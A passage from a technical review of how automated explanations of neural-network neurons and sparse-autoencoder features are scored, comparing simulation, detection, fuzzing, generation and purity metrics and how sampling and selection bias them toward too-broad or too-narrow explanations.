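$$r \approx \frac{S}{\sqrt{N}\,\sqrt{Q}},$$

where $S$ is the sum of the activations on the labelled inputs, $N$ is the number of labels, and $Q$ is the sum of the squared activations on all inputs. Removing half the labels at random halves both $S$ and $N$, which multiplies $r$ by $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71. Doubling the labels at random leaves $S$ almost unchanged and doubles $N$, which also multiplies $r$ by 0.71. (In the simulations of Oikarinen and colleagues, the score of a perfectly explained rare neuron did fall by this amount in both tests.)

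Any explanation with a clearly positive correlation will therefore pass, however uneven the neuron's activations are. But a token-only explanation keeps the label on the strongest activation and loses the labels on the weak ones, so the labels it loses aren't random.

For the neuron with a strong meaning A and a weaker, more common meaning B, the score depends on which labels are removed. Labels on both meanings score 0.84. Removing half of them at random lowers the score to 0.60, as the test requires. Removing all the labels on B, which are three quarters of the total, raises it to 0.89, whereas removing the same number at random would have lowered it to 0.42.

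The neuron doesn't need two meanings for this to happen. The next table shows what happens when a tester removes half the labels from a neuron with one meaning and varying activations:

| Activations on the inputs where the neuron fires | All labels | Random half removed | Weakest half removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Spread evenly between zero and a maximum | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
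| Many weak and few strong (exponential) | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

If the activations are spread evenly, an explanation that covers only the stronger half already scores higher than one that covers them all. On any such neuron, correlation would fail a Missing Labels Test that removed the weakest labels. The labels here are all 1s and 0s, as in the tests of Oikarinen and colleagues. A simulator that instead predicted the right activation strengths from a full explanation would score 1 in every row.

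Their version with real categories doesn't fill the gap. For the Missing Labels Test, they replaced each broad category with its largest subcategory, regardless of how strongly the neuron responded to it. Correlation fell for every neuron, but these were output neurons, which are trained to activate similarly on every member of their category, so their activations varied little within it. For the hidden neurons, they defined the correct explanation as the label that best matched the top 0.5% of activations. That definition already leaves out weaker meanings, so the test couldn't detect their absence.

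The Extra Labels Test doesn't have this weakness when the correlation is calculated over all text. If the neuron doesn't activate on an occurrence of "stop", a false label there lowers the correlation as much as a false label on any other token where the neuron is inactive.

### Other ways of comparing predictions with activations

Replacing each activation with its rank limits the influence of large activations, but the resulting rank correlation failed both of Oikarinen and colleagues' tests. With ranks, the highest activation counts for only one place more than the second highest. The score fell for only 64% of neurons when labels were missing and 49% when there were extra ones. On neurons with a known function, rank correlation scored 0.0853, the lowest of all the measures compared. Most inputs neither activate the neuron nor fit the explanation, and their ranks largely determine the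 result.

F1 passes both tests. It treats an input as either activating or not, so missing a weak firing lowers the score as much as missing a strong one. In the two-meaning example, an explanation that names only A has an F1 score of 0.4, and one that names both has a score of 1. But F1 depends on the threshold chosen for what counts as firing. If the threshold lies between B's activation of 3 and A's of 10, the explanation that names only A scores 1 and the one that names both scores 0.4. On neurons with a known function, F1 averaged 0.8140, below the correlation's 0.8765, probably because sorting activations into two classes loses information and no single threshold suits every neuron.

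### Scoring on all text has its own problems

If five random texts are too few, the simplest solution is to use many more, but this costs more and makes the score sensitive to occasional labelling errors. In their later crowdsourcing study, Oikarinen and colleagues found that individual raters mislabelled about 13% of images. If three raters vote on each image and err independently, the majority is wrong about 4.6% of the time. For a neuron that fires on one image in 1,000, false positives would outnumber true positives by 48 to one, and a perfect explanation would score about 0.14.

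The problem shrank when the votes were combined with an estimate of how likely the concept was to appear in the image, because a few stray votes for a rare concept then counted for little. This cut the number of ratings needed for the same accuracy to about a fifth.

A simulator can make stray errors too. If it wrongly marks one token in 1,000, and the neuron fires on one in 100,000, the correct explanation scores about 0.1 over all text. A low score would then reflect the simulator's errors more than the quality of the explanation. Top-and-random sampling has the advantage of avoiding most of this noise.

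Instead, testers might keep a small sample and correct for its bias, as Oikarinen and colleagues did in the crowdsourcing study. The corrected estimates of the frequencies and averages that the correlation depends on are right on average over many samples, but the estimates from any one sample can still be badly wrong.

For example, the "don't stop" neuron fires on 10 of the 100 occurrences of "stop" in a million tokens. Under their sampling formula, an occurrence that activates the neuron is about 100,000 times as likely to enter the sample as one that doesn't. A sample of 300 tokens would have a 97% chance of containing no "stop" on which the neuron is inactive. The weights can't correct for occurrences missing from the sample, so the estimate for "the word *stop*" would come out near 1 instead of 0.32. The problem should be milder for the vision neurons in their study, which are seldom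 completely inactive.

A tester can avoid this problem by choosing some test texts based on the explanation alone. If the explanation is "the word *stop*", the tester can search for the word, count how often it occurs, and pick a few occurrences at random, whether or not the neuron fires on them.

### Which fault belongs to which

Comparing an explanation's score over all text with its score on ten test texts separates the effect of the correlation from the effect of the choice of texts. For the "don't stop" neuron, the explanation "the word *stop*" scores 0.32 over all text and 1 on the test texts, so most of its undeserved score comes from how the texts were chosen.

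For the neuron with two meanings, the correlation is mostly at fault. An explanation that names only A scores 0.89 over all text, and the sampling raises that by only 0.11, to 1.00.

Larger or better-chosen samples would prevent most of the cases in which "the word *stop*" wrongly outranks a longer explanation. But on any texts that represent the two-meaning neuron's ordinary use, the correlation will still rank A alone above an explanation that gives both meanings equal weight. To fix this, either the explanation has to specify that the neuron fires more weakly for B, or the score has to give weak firings more weight.

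## Scores that check whether an explanation gets the context right

In simulation, a language model predicts a number for every token, which takes a lot of compute and limits the test to a few texts. Several newer scores use a simpler task, so testers can include more texts and choose them more carefully. Few of these scores detect both explanations that are too broad and explanations that are too narrow. Some detect only the first kind, such as "the word *stop*" for the "don't stop" neuron, and others detect only the second, such as an explanation that names only the stronger of a neuron's two meanings.

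### Detection and fuzzing

In detection, a language model reads an explanation and several short texts, and judges whether each text as a whole activates the neuron. Paulo and colleagues give it five texts at a time in random order, and it replies with a list of ones and zeros. Their main tests use 100 texts that activate each feature and 100 random texts that don't activate it. Detection is more forgiving than simulation because the model doesn't have to identify the token on which the feature fires.

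Fuzzing does test the token. The language model sees texts with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. In the version EleutherAI describes, all the texts activate the feature. The tester takes seven texts at each of ten levels of activation strength, then marks the correct tokens in five and random wrong tokens in the other two.

For the "don't stop" neuron, the correctly marked texts would have "stop" marked, and the others might have "music" or "until" marked. The explanation "the word *stop*" is enough to classify all seventy correctly. Every "stop" that activates the neuron already follows the right words, so leaving those words out of the explanation doesn't lower its score.

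Both tests are much cheaper than simulation. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring features on 100 texts each:

| Score | Input tokens per feature | Cost per 100,000 features, Llama 70B | Cost per 100,000 features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
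| Simulation, one token at a time | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Newer models have replaced both, so the ratios matter more than the prices. The cheaper form of simulation needs the model's probabilities for its prompt tokens, which the providers of the leading closed models did not reveal. Without these probabilities, simulation costs about 30 times as much as detection.

### When the two scores disagree

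Paulo and colleagues recommend using both fuzzing and detection, because a gap between the two scores can show what is wrong with an explanation. An explanation that names the right tokens but not their contexts can score high on fuzzing and noticeably lower on detection, especially if the tokens are common.

One of their features, from layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B, shows this pattern. It fires on "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because Magento…". The explanation describes verbs that link a subject to further information, often in a formal tone. It scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The scoring model recognised the verbs when they were marked, but without the marks it misclassified both texts that activate the feature and texts that don't.

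When an explanation scores much higher on fuzzing than on simulation, the problem may instead be that it doesn't specify which tokens activate the feature. One explanation, URLs with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. Fuzzing only required the model to recognise that the marked text was part of a link, while simulation required it to predict which parts of the link activated the feature.

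Across 800 explanations, detection had a rank correlation of 0.73 with fuzzing and 0.44 with simulation. On a separate set of 100 features, replacing Llama 70B with a better simulator, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raised the correlation between detection and simulation only from 0.31 to 0.38. Detection therefore seems to measure something that simulation largely misses, though these correlations compare explanations of different features rather than rival explanations of the same feature.

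The diagnostic depends on the scoring model being good at both tasks. EleutherAI's earlier tests with an older model found no correlation between fuzzing and detection for explanations written from randomly sampled texts. Looking at individual features, the researchers found that the model was very poor at rejecting texts with the wrong tokens marked, even though those tokens were random. A model that accepts every marking gets a fuzzing score no better than chance, which would hide the gap.

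Paulo and colleagues also compared the scores with human judgement. People read 700 texts and rated how well 81 explanations fitted them, on a four-point scale from unrelated to a description of the tokens' activation. These were the rank correlations with the human ratings:

| Score | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Simulation | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 |
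| Embedding | 0.32 |

Surprisal scoring measures how much an explanation helps a language model predict the activating texts. Embedding scoring uses a small model to turn the explanation and each text into lists of numbers, then measures how similar they are. It would cost only about $50 per 100,000 features, but its scores agree least with people's judgments.

With 81 explanations, the difference between 0.69 and 0.60 could be due to chance. Agreement with people is also weak evidence that a score catches missing context. Someone who reads "don't stop" with "stop" marked may well accept "the word *stop*" as a good explanation, since nothing in that text contradicts it.

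### Weaker activations count in detection

Detection corrects one fault of the simulation score. The neuron from the earlier example has an activation of 10 on meaning A and 3 on meaning B, and B is three times as common. If the activating texts come equally from every level of activation strength, about 25 of the 100 contain A and 75 contain B. An explanation that names only A gets the texts with A right and the texts with B wrong.

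Researchers often report detection as balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of activating texts and the share of silent texts that the model judges correctly. Guessing gives 0.5. With the explanation that names only A, the model correctly judges a quarter of the activating texts and all of the silent ones, so the explanation scores 0.625. An explanation that names both meanings scores 1, even if it leaves out how strongly each one activates the neuron. The simulation score over all text was higher for the explanation that names only A.

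A score can give weak activations too much weight. EleutherAI found that these activations tend to be less related to a feature's apparent meaning, especially in smaller autoencoders. If some of them are noise, even a good explanation will lose marks for failing to predict them.

### Random texts rarely expose a missing context

Detection is much worse at catching explanations that are too broad. The "don't stop" neuron doesn't fire on 90 occurrences of "stop" per million tokens. If each text has 32 tokens, the length that Paulo and colleagues show their explainer, only about 0.29% of random texts contain one of these occurrences, so there is a 75% chance that none of the 100 non-activating test texts does. In that case, "the word *stop*" classifies all 200 texts correctly, as the right explanation would.

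The lower cost of detection doesn't solve this. For the price of simulating 100 texts with the cheaper method, a tester could run detection on about 600. If 500 of those were random silent texts, they would contain one or two silent "stops" on average, which would hardly change the score.

The outcome depends on how common the word is:

| Frequency of silent occurrences | Random texts that contain one | Expected balanced accuracy of the token-only explanation |
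|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 tokens | 0.3% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 tokens | 3.2% | 98.4% |
| 1 in 100 tokens | 27.5% | 86.2% |
| 1 in 20 tokens | 80.6% | 59.7% |

This is why the gap between fuzzing and detection showed up for a feature that fires on "is" but would almost never appear for one that fires on "stop". Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random texts where the feature doesn't fire can't show whether it fires on a token everywhere or only in certain contexts.

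Balanced accuracy also hides the error, because it gives the firing texts and the silent texts equal weight, however many there are of each. The explanation wrongly accepts only 0.29% of silent texts, but the neuron fires on a "stop" in only about 0.03% of texts. False matches therefore outnumber true ones by nine to one, so the explanation's precision is still 0.1.

For the same reason, balanced accuracy fails the Extra Labels Test that Oikarinen and colleagues devised for overly broad explanations. If a neuron fires on a share $\gamma$ of inputs, doubling the labels at random lowers the balanced accuracy of a perfect explanation by

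$$\frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)} .$$

When the neuron fires on one input in 1,000, this is 0.0005, below the 0.001 that the test requires. AUC, which researchers also use to report detection, also fails the test. It is the probability that a randomly chosen activating text gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen non-activating one, and it equals balanced accuracy when ratings are only yes or no. On real neurons, the extra labels lowered balanced accuracy in 54% of cases and AUC in 59%.

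### Hard negatives

Testers can fix this by including hard negatives. Suppose a tester replaces half of the 100 texts that don't activate the neuron with texts that contain "stop" but still don't activate it. The explanation "the word *stop*" wrongly predicts activation on all 50, so its balanced accuracy falls to 0.75, while the correct explanation still scores 1.

To find such texts, EleutherAI took each feature, found the ten others with the most similar directions, and used their top activating texts as the silent examples in detection. A large autoencoder often divides a concept among several narrow features, so the features closest to one for "don't stop" might fire on "bus stop" or on "stop" as a command.

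Balanced accuracy fell from over 80% to roughly chance. It rose again when the texts came from less similar features. EleutherAI concluded that its explanations were not specific enough to distinguish very similar contexts.

Part of the drop may come from the test itself, because similar features often fire on the same texts and EleutherAI didn't remove the overlap. If a feature fires on some of the texts taken from similar features, the test marks a correct explanation wrong on those texts. But this can't easily account for the whole drop. An otherwise perfect explanation scores $1 - c/2$ if the feature fires on a share $c$ of the supposedly silent texts, so it would fall to the level of guessing only if the feature fired on nearly all of them. Some of the explanations were therefore probably too broad, though the average score doesn't show how many named only a token. A more accurate test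 would check the feature's own activations and discard any supposedly silent text on which it fires.

Hard negatives can also come from similar texts. EleutherAI suggested having a language model replace the words around the marked token in a fuzzing example. Changing "don't stop" to "must stop" would keep the marked word but probably stop the neuron from activating, which would give fuzzing the counterexamples it lacks. Ma and colleagues' search for close negative sentences serves a similar purpose.

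A test with hard negatives doesn't measure how serious an error is. Suppose another neuron fires on 90% of all occurrences of "stop". "The word *stop*" is then a fairly good explanation, with a precision of 0.9. But when hard negatives replace half of the silent texts, the explanation scores 0.75, the same as for the neuron that fires on only 10%, because the score depends on how many hard negatives the tester chose to include.

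The tester can measure the size of the error by drawing occurrences of the word at random and counting how often the neuron fires. With 50 occurrences of "stop" and a true precision of 0.1, the estimate would usually fall between about 0.02 and 0.18. That is accurate enough to distinguish this neuron from one that fires on most occurrences.

### Having a language model write the texts

In generation scoring, a language model reads the explanation and writes texts that should activate the neuron. The tester then runs the texts through the network and scores the explanation by the fraction that do. Given "the word *stop*", the model might write "Please stop the car" or "We missed our stop", neither of which activates the "don't stop" neuron. If one text in ten has the right context, this explanation scores about 0.1, while the correct explanation scores 1.

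Generation scoring therefore gives a rough estimate of precision without a search for hard negatives. EleutherAI tried it on 300 explanations of GPT-2 features, with ten texts for each. For a significant fraction of the explanations, the model did not write texts that activated the feature. EleutherAI suggested that the explanations may have left out essential context, or that the model may have been bad at writing the texts. It proposed using the score to look for context-dependent features with overly broad explanations.

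The estimate is noisy with so few texts. If each of the ten sentences has a one-in-ten chance of activating the neuron, there is a 35% chance that none do and a 26% chance that at least two do. The estimate also depends on which sentences the language model tends to write. A model that often writes "don't stop" when asked for a sentence containing "stop" would make the token-only explanation look better than it is.

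Generation scoring can't detect an explanation that is too narrow. A language model given "*stop* after *don't*" will write ten sentences that all activate the neuron, so the explanation scores 1 even though the neuron also fires after "can't". Oikarinen and colleagues argue that any test that uses only generated texts has this weakness. The tester knows that the generated texts match the explanation but doesn't know which other texts do, so the test can't count firings outside the explanation.

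Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, combine a generation-based score with three others. They call it clarity. A language model writes texts from the explanation, and the tester compares the feature's activations on them with its activations on random natural texts. If $P$ is the probability that a generated text activates the feature more strongly than a random one, clarity is

$$\lvert 2P - 1 \rvert .$$

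For the explanation "the word *stop*", a tenth of the generated texts win the comparison and nearly all the rest tie at zero. If a tie counts as half a win, $P$ is 0.55 and clarity is 0.1, whereas the correct explanation has a clarity of 1.

One of their real examples resembles the "don't stop" neuron. The feature responds to the idiom of having something "under one's belt", but its explanation was just "belt". Clarity was low because generated texts about belts didn't strongly activate the feature. Responsiveness and purity, which rely on natural texts, were both high, so they didn't reveal that the explanation lacked context.

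Puri and colleagues also found that clarity falls in larger autoencoders. The clarity of their own explanations dropped from 0.57 with about 16,000 features to 0.46 with about 65,000, while purity fell only from 0.69 to 0.66. They suggest that larger autoencoders divide concepts more finely, which makes the exact concept harder to put into words. This fits what Gao and colleagues expected, that overly broad explanations become a bigger problem as features become narrower.

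### Purity

Purity comes from the same paper, and later work has adopted it. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which writes explanations in a structured language, uses both purity and clarity, and van der Ben and colleagues used purity in 2026. To calculate it, a language model rates natural texts on how clearly they express the explanation: 0 for not at all, 1 for partly and 2 for clearly. The tester discards the texts rated 1 and ranks the rest by how strongly they activate the feature. Purity is the average precision of that ranking,

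$$\sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j ,$$

where $p_j$ is the share of texts above activation threshold $j$ that match the explanation, and $r_j$ is the share of all matching texts that lie above it.

"Precision" usually means the share of matching texts on which the neuron fires, but here $p_j$ is the share of strongly activating texts that match the explanation. Purity is therefore low if the neuron also fires strongly on something the explanation doesn't mention. Puri and colleagues use low purity mainly as a sign of polysemanticity.

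Purity can detect an omitted meaning only if that meaning activates the neuron strongly enough. For the neuron with meanings A and B, every text with A ranks above every text with B. An explanation that names only A gets a purity of 1, because all the texts that match it are at the top of the ranking. If A and B activated the neuron equally, the same explanation would get 0.25.

Purity can also detect an explanation that is too broad if the sample contains hard negatives. Over all text, "the word *stop*" has a purity of about 0.1, because nine tenths of the matching texts are at the bottom of the ranking. If the neuron activates on every "stop" in the sample, the explanation's purity is 1. The "belt" explanation may have scored well for the same reason.

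The table below compares the tests on the two running examples, assuming the language model makes no mistakes. Detection and fuzzing use balanced accuracy, and their activating texts come from every level of activation strength. Only the test with hard negatives includes a silent "stop".

| Test | "The word *stop*" (too broad) | Meaning A only (too narrow) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, top-and-random sampling | 1 | 1 |
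| Fuzzing | 1 | 0.625 |
| Detection, random silent texts | 1 | 0.625 |
| Detection, half hard negatives | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| Generation | 0.1 | 1 |
| Purity | 1 | 1 |

The correct explanation would score 1 on every test. Only detection with hard negatives gives both faulty explanations lower scores, though a tester could get the same result by combining generation with ordinary detection.

Purity revealed problems that simulation scores missed. Puri and colleagues examined 1,000 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using explanations from an earlier project. Many explanations with high simulation scores had low purity. The 10% with the highest simulation scores had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the full set, and their purity was worse. Low purity usually means that strong activations fall outside the explanation, so these explanations were probably too narrow.

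### Sampling inputs by their expected contribution

Another remedy is to keep the correlation but test it on inputs from the neuron's whole range. This is what Oikarinen and colleagues did in their crowdsourcing study of vision neurons. Their method, importance sampling, draws informative images more often and corrects for it. If $p_i$ is the chance of drawing image $i$ in a uniform sample and $q_i$ is its chance under the new scheme, the estimated correlation from $n$ sampled images is

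$$\hat r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{p_i}{q_i}\,\bar a_i\,\bar c_i ,$$

where $\bar a_i$ is the neuron's activation and $\bar c_i$ is the raters' label, both rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An image that is 50 times as likely to enter the sample counts for a fiftieth as much. Top-and-random scoring has no such correction, so its strong activations are both overrepresented and fully counted.

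The full study covered 100 neurons in each of two networks, with explanations from five methods. For each explanation, two raters labelled 90 images, which cost $0.72, or $720 in total. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that the same accuracy would have cost $108,000 with uniform sampling and ordinary ways of combining the ratings. They expected the estimated correlations to be off by 12% to 16% on average.

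Oikarinen and Weng's linear method, limited here to one concept per neuron, produced the best explanations, with an average score of 0.195. CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.160, and the other three methods each averaged about 0.12. Two of those three use large language models to write detailed descriptions. Oikarinen and colleagues think these descriptions scored poorly partly because they cover only the strongest activations, which makes them too specific.

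SigLIP, the image-matching model that helped choose the linear explanations, also guided the sampling and helped combine the ratings. This may have given those explanations an advantage, but they still came first in both networks when the ratings were combined without SigLIP.

Language researchers could use the same design, perhaps with a small embedding model to supply the rough guesses. They would still have to choose some texts by the explanation alone, because the design would rarely sample a text where "stop" appears but the neuron doesn't activate.

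### How consistent the scores are

A score is of little use if it changes whenever the tester draws new texts. Van der Ben and colleagues tested this with about 250 features from each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They changed one part of the procedure at a time and measured how well each feature's score held up, using the intraclass correlation coefficient:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}} .$$

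The first variance is the spread between features, and the second is the spread of a single feature's scores when the procedure changes. A value of 1 means that each feature always gets the same score. A value near 0 means that a feature's scores differ from each other as much as they differ from those of other features. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. The paper treats anything below 0.5 as poor. Each cell gives the value for Pythia first and Apertus second:

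| Score | New draw of texts | Different explainer | Reworded explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | −0.021, −0.049 | 0.568, 0.435 | 0.860, 0.930 |
| Detection | 0.178, 0.071 | 0.747, 0.846 | 0.824, 0.926 |
| Fuzzing | 0.349, 0.162 | 0.295, 0.129 | 0.240, 0.267 |
| Purity | −0.010, −0.078 | 0.480, 0.289 | 0.650, 0.849 |

A feature's simulation score on one draw of texts was essentially useless for predicting its score on the next. The averages over all features did not reveal this because they barely changed between draws. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten highest-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the ten highest on another about as much as expected by chance, or less.

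Van der Ben and colleagues call detection the most stable score overall and fuzzing unreliable under every change. Fuzzing did have the highest values for the draws, but even those were poor. When only the explanation's wording changed, fuzzing did far worse than the other scores. A score that varies so much between paraphrases is probably responding to wording as well as meaning.

Part of the instability comes from the experiment's design. Each draw took ten texts from the 100 that activated a feature most strongly, and the explainer wrote a new explanation from them. A change in score could reflect a different explanation as well as different test texts. Detection used ten activating texts and ten random texts that did not activate the feature, so a single misjudged text changed the score by 0.05. The paper's simulation prompt specifies one number per text, so the simulation results may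 not apply to simulation with a prediction for every token.

The study measures only how consistent a score is, and a score can be consistently wrong. Detection with random texts that don't activate the feature would rate "the word *stop*" close to 1 on almost any sample, so resampling would not reveal the mistake. The coefficients also describe how consistently a score separates different features, whereas choosing between a token-only explanation and a fuller one means comparing two explanations of the same feature.

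The results for reworded explanations are encouraging for that choice. When the test texts stayed the same, paraphrases of an explanation got similar scores under both simulation and detection. Anyone comparing two explanations of a neuron should therefore score both on the same texts, including the hard negatives, because choosing new texts could easily change the scores by more than the difference between the two explanations.

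## What happens when explanations are written and selected for a high score

Developers also use the simulation score to choose explanations. Some use a language model to write many explanations for each neuron, then keep the highest-scoring one and train new explainers on the explanations they kept. A fault in the score can then affect which explanations they publish. Bias can also enter before scoring, because many explainers see only the texts that activate a neuron most strongly.

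### The examples the explainer sees

Paulo and colleagues showed the explainer the highest-activating texts, a random selection of all activating texts, or an equal number from each decile (a tenth of the activating texts, ranked by activation strength). They then scored the explanations of more than 500 features with detection and fuzzing, using activating texts from every decile.

Explanations written from top examples scored lower on average than those written from random or decile samples. They were better at ruling out non-activating texts but identified fewer of the activating ones, especially those with the weakest activations. Random and decile sampling gave almost the same results, as expected, because taking equal numbers from ten equal-sized groups produces about the same mix as a random draw.

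Sampling examples from the whole activation range, instead of only the top, can make an explanation better or worse. For one feature, the top examples led to an explanation about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Examples from the whole range led to one that also covered zones, cushions, "buff" and the television show *Buffy*. For another feature, the top examples showed clearly that it responds to food, but examples from the whole range led to a vague explanation about words near prepositions and articles.

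| Feature | Examples shown to the explainer | Fuzzing accuracy | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffers | Top | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Buffers | Whole range | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Food | Top | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Food | Whole range | 0.57 | 0.54 |

If none of the 100 silent texts matched the narrower buffer explanation, its detection accuracy of 0.74 means that only 48 of the 100 activating texts did. Paulo and colleagues point out that testing only on the most strongly activating texts would not reveal this kind of loss. The explainer was given the same kind of text, so an explanation that fits those examples will usually fit the test texts too.

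Broader sampling would also help with the neuron that has a strong meaning A and a weaker meaning B. About thirty of forty random activating examples would contain B, which the top examples leave out.

Broader sampling helps less with the "don't stop" neuron, because "stop" follows a negation in all its activating texts, strong or weak. A good explainer might infer that the negation matters, since forty ordinary uses of "stop" would almost never all follow one. But only a text that contains "stop" and doesn't activate the neuron would rule out the explanation "the word *stop*", and Paulo and colleagues show their explainer only activating texts.

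### Choosing the highest-scoring candidate

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, used the simulation score to select explanations for all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They worked at Transluce, an interpretability start-up. Their procedure had four main steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 50 candidate explanations for each of 2,000 neurons. Each prompt contained 10 to 20 of the neuron's highest-activating texts, and the team varied the prompts to make the candidates more diverse.
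2. A simulator predicted the neuron's activations from each candidate on 25 new texts, of which 20 were top-activating and 5 were random.
3. The team kept the candidate with the highest simulation score for each neuron, and trained GPT-4o-mini to write explanations like these winners.
4. The trained explainer wrote 25 candidates for every neuron in the model, and the highest-scoring one went into a public database.

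The whole database cost about $0.046 per neuron. Training the explainer on the highest-scoring explanations also cut the number of candidates it needed to reach the same score from an estimated 150 to 50.

The selected explanations averaged 0.61 on new texts for 100 neurons, compared with 0.55 for a human expert's explanations, and scored higher for 75 of the neurons. However, the human explanations were also selected for high scores. Choi and colleagues chose the expert from four people because that person's scores were consistently higher, and the expert could revise each explanation after seeing its score. The expert tried about three explanations per neuron and the model tried 25, so some of the difference may come from the number of attempts.

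The simulator could also have favoured the model's explanations. Choi and colleagues trained it in two rounds, first on randomly chosen candidates and then on the candidates that the first simulator had scored highest. They warn that a trained simulator can learn connections between wording and activations that people wouldn't recognise, and may then give higher scores to explanations that are harder to interpret. When they used a larger simulator without this training, the model's explanations still scored higher on average than the expert's (0.38 against 0.34), so the training can't account for all of the advantage.

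Choi and colleagues included the five random texts to penalise explanations that are too broad. Excluding a fixed opening that every text shares, these five texts contain at most 325 tokens in total, about as many as the random half of OpenAI's test. With so few tokens, they would rarely include a "stop" that doesn't activate the neuron, so the explanation "the word *stop*" would rarely be penalised.

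### How selection magnifies a wrong ranking

Suppose an explainer writes a token-only explanation one time in ten and the correct explanation the other nine times. The table gives the chance that the token-only explanation wins when a developer keeps the highest-scoring candidate and breaks ties at random:

| Number of candidates | Both score the same | Token-only scores slightly higher | Token-only scores lower |
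|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 10% | 41% | 0.001% |
| 25 | 10% | 93% | nearly 0% |
| 50 | 10% | 99.5% | nearly 0% |

Selecting the highest-scoring explanation leaves the token-only explanation as common as before if the score merely fails to penalise it. But if the score ranks it first, even by a tiny margin, selection will pick it almost every time, even if the explainer writes it only occasionally. Training on the selected explanations would then make the next explainer produce it more often. When the ranking is right, the same process is very useful because it almost eliminates the bad explanation.

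Real candidates vary more than this, and the explainer's mistakes may not be independent. The small margin is realistic, though, because the correct explanation can score lower than the token-only one if the simulator misses a single firing. Liu and colleagues also keep the highest-scoring version in each round of rewriting, so the same argument applies to their method.

Selecting explanations for high scores may make token-only explanations more common, but nobody appears to have measured whether it does. Indirect evidence comes from two earlier comparisons on neurons in the same Llama model. Puri and colleagues found that the explanations with the highest simulation scores had worse purity than the full set. Avrahamy and colleagues found that explanations selected with a simulator did worse than their own explanations on texts outside the top 100. Either result could be due to top-activating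 examples as much as to selection.

Choi and colleagues list five candidate explanations for one neuron. The highest-scoring one, at 0.86, is close to a list of tokens, naming word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB". The next, about particular capital letters, scored 0.28, and the other three, about technical terms or reliability, scored less than 0.1. The top explanation may well be right, because the neuron's activating texts are in several languages and share no obvious topic. No candidate combined the fragments with a context, so this example doesn't show a token list outscoring a fuller explanation.

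The team also checked whether selection had overfitted the explanations to the 25 scoring texts. Scores on new texts differed by only 0.04 on average, so there was little such overfitting. But scores can stay the same on new texts if those texts are just as unlikely to contain "stop" in a context where the neuron doesn't activate. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they scored explanations mostly on top-activating texts. After early trials of a tool that uses the database, they called for a score that measures precision, because people who want to steer a model need to know about related contexts where a neuron is not relevant.

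### Selecting and training by other standards

*SAEExplainer* (2026) trains an explainer with preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the better of two outputs, and uses feature activations to guide the choice. In one example, the existing explanation for a feature was third-person singular verbs, but texts written from that explanation did not activate the feature. The new explanation was the word "Hates" within film titles, which names both the token and its context. For another feature, the existing explanation was web development instructions, and the new one specified the programming language Dart.

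These are two selected cases, but they suggest that measuring a neuron's activations on newly written texts can show that an explanation is too broad. Selecting explanations by those activations alone would still let through ones that are too narrow, as generation scoring does.

*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) filters explanations with a language model prompted to treat the highest-activating span as "primary evidence". An explanation can include context that changes the span's meaning, but the evidence must stay close to the span. "*Stop* after a negation" would probably pass, but an explanation of a feature that depends on the topic or dialect of a whole passage might not, because the prompt also rules out rewarding explanations that describe only the sentence's topic.

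Some researchers use high-scoring explanations as reference answers. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* compared its new explanations with GPT-4's published ones, mostly for neurons whose published explanations had high simulation scores, and treated greater similarity as a sign of quality. If the published explanation is "the word *stop*", a new explanation that adds the missing negation could score lower because it differs. Huang and colleagues found low precision among high-scoring explanations, which makes this a real risk.

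### Human ratings and simulation scores

The same paper also compared simulation scores with human ratings. Its five prompts gave the explainer the same kind of information in different formats. The original prompt listed every token with its activation. The "summary" prompt gave the plain text followed by a list of its most active tokens. The "highlight" prompt put those tokens in brackets within the text. The other two combined these formats, and one of them included activation values.

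Five of the paper's authors rated the explanations from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them. They made 240 evaluations for each explainer model. The simulation scores in the table are averages over a larger set of neurons:

| Prompt | GPT-3.5: simulation score | GPT-3.5: human rating | GPT-4: simulation score | GPT-4: human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1718 | 3.487 | 0.1745 | 4.367 |
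| Summary | 0.2123 | 4.308 | 0.1742 | 4.396 |
| Highlight | 0.1893 | 4.054 | 0.1737 | 4.271 |
| Highlight and summary | 0.2065 | 4.196 | 0.1681 | 4.350 |
| Highlight, summary and values | 0.1974 | 3.842 | 0.1715 | 4.312 |

With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, ranking the prompts by human ratings or by simulation score gave nearly the same order. The summary prompt came first and the original last in both rankings, and only third and fourth place differed. With GPT-4, the prompt that combined highlighting and a summary had the lowest simulation score, yet raters picked its explanation as the best slightly more often than any other. None of the differences between prompts with GPT-4 was statistically significant, so this mismatch may not be real.

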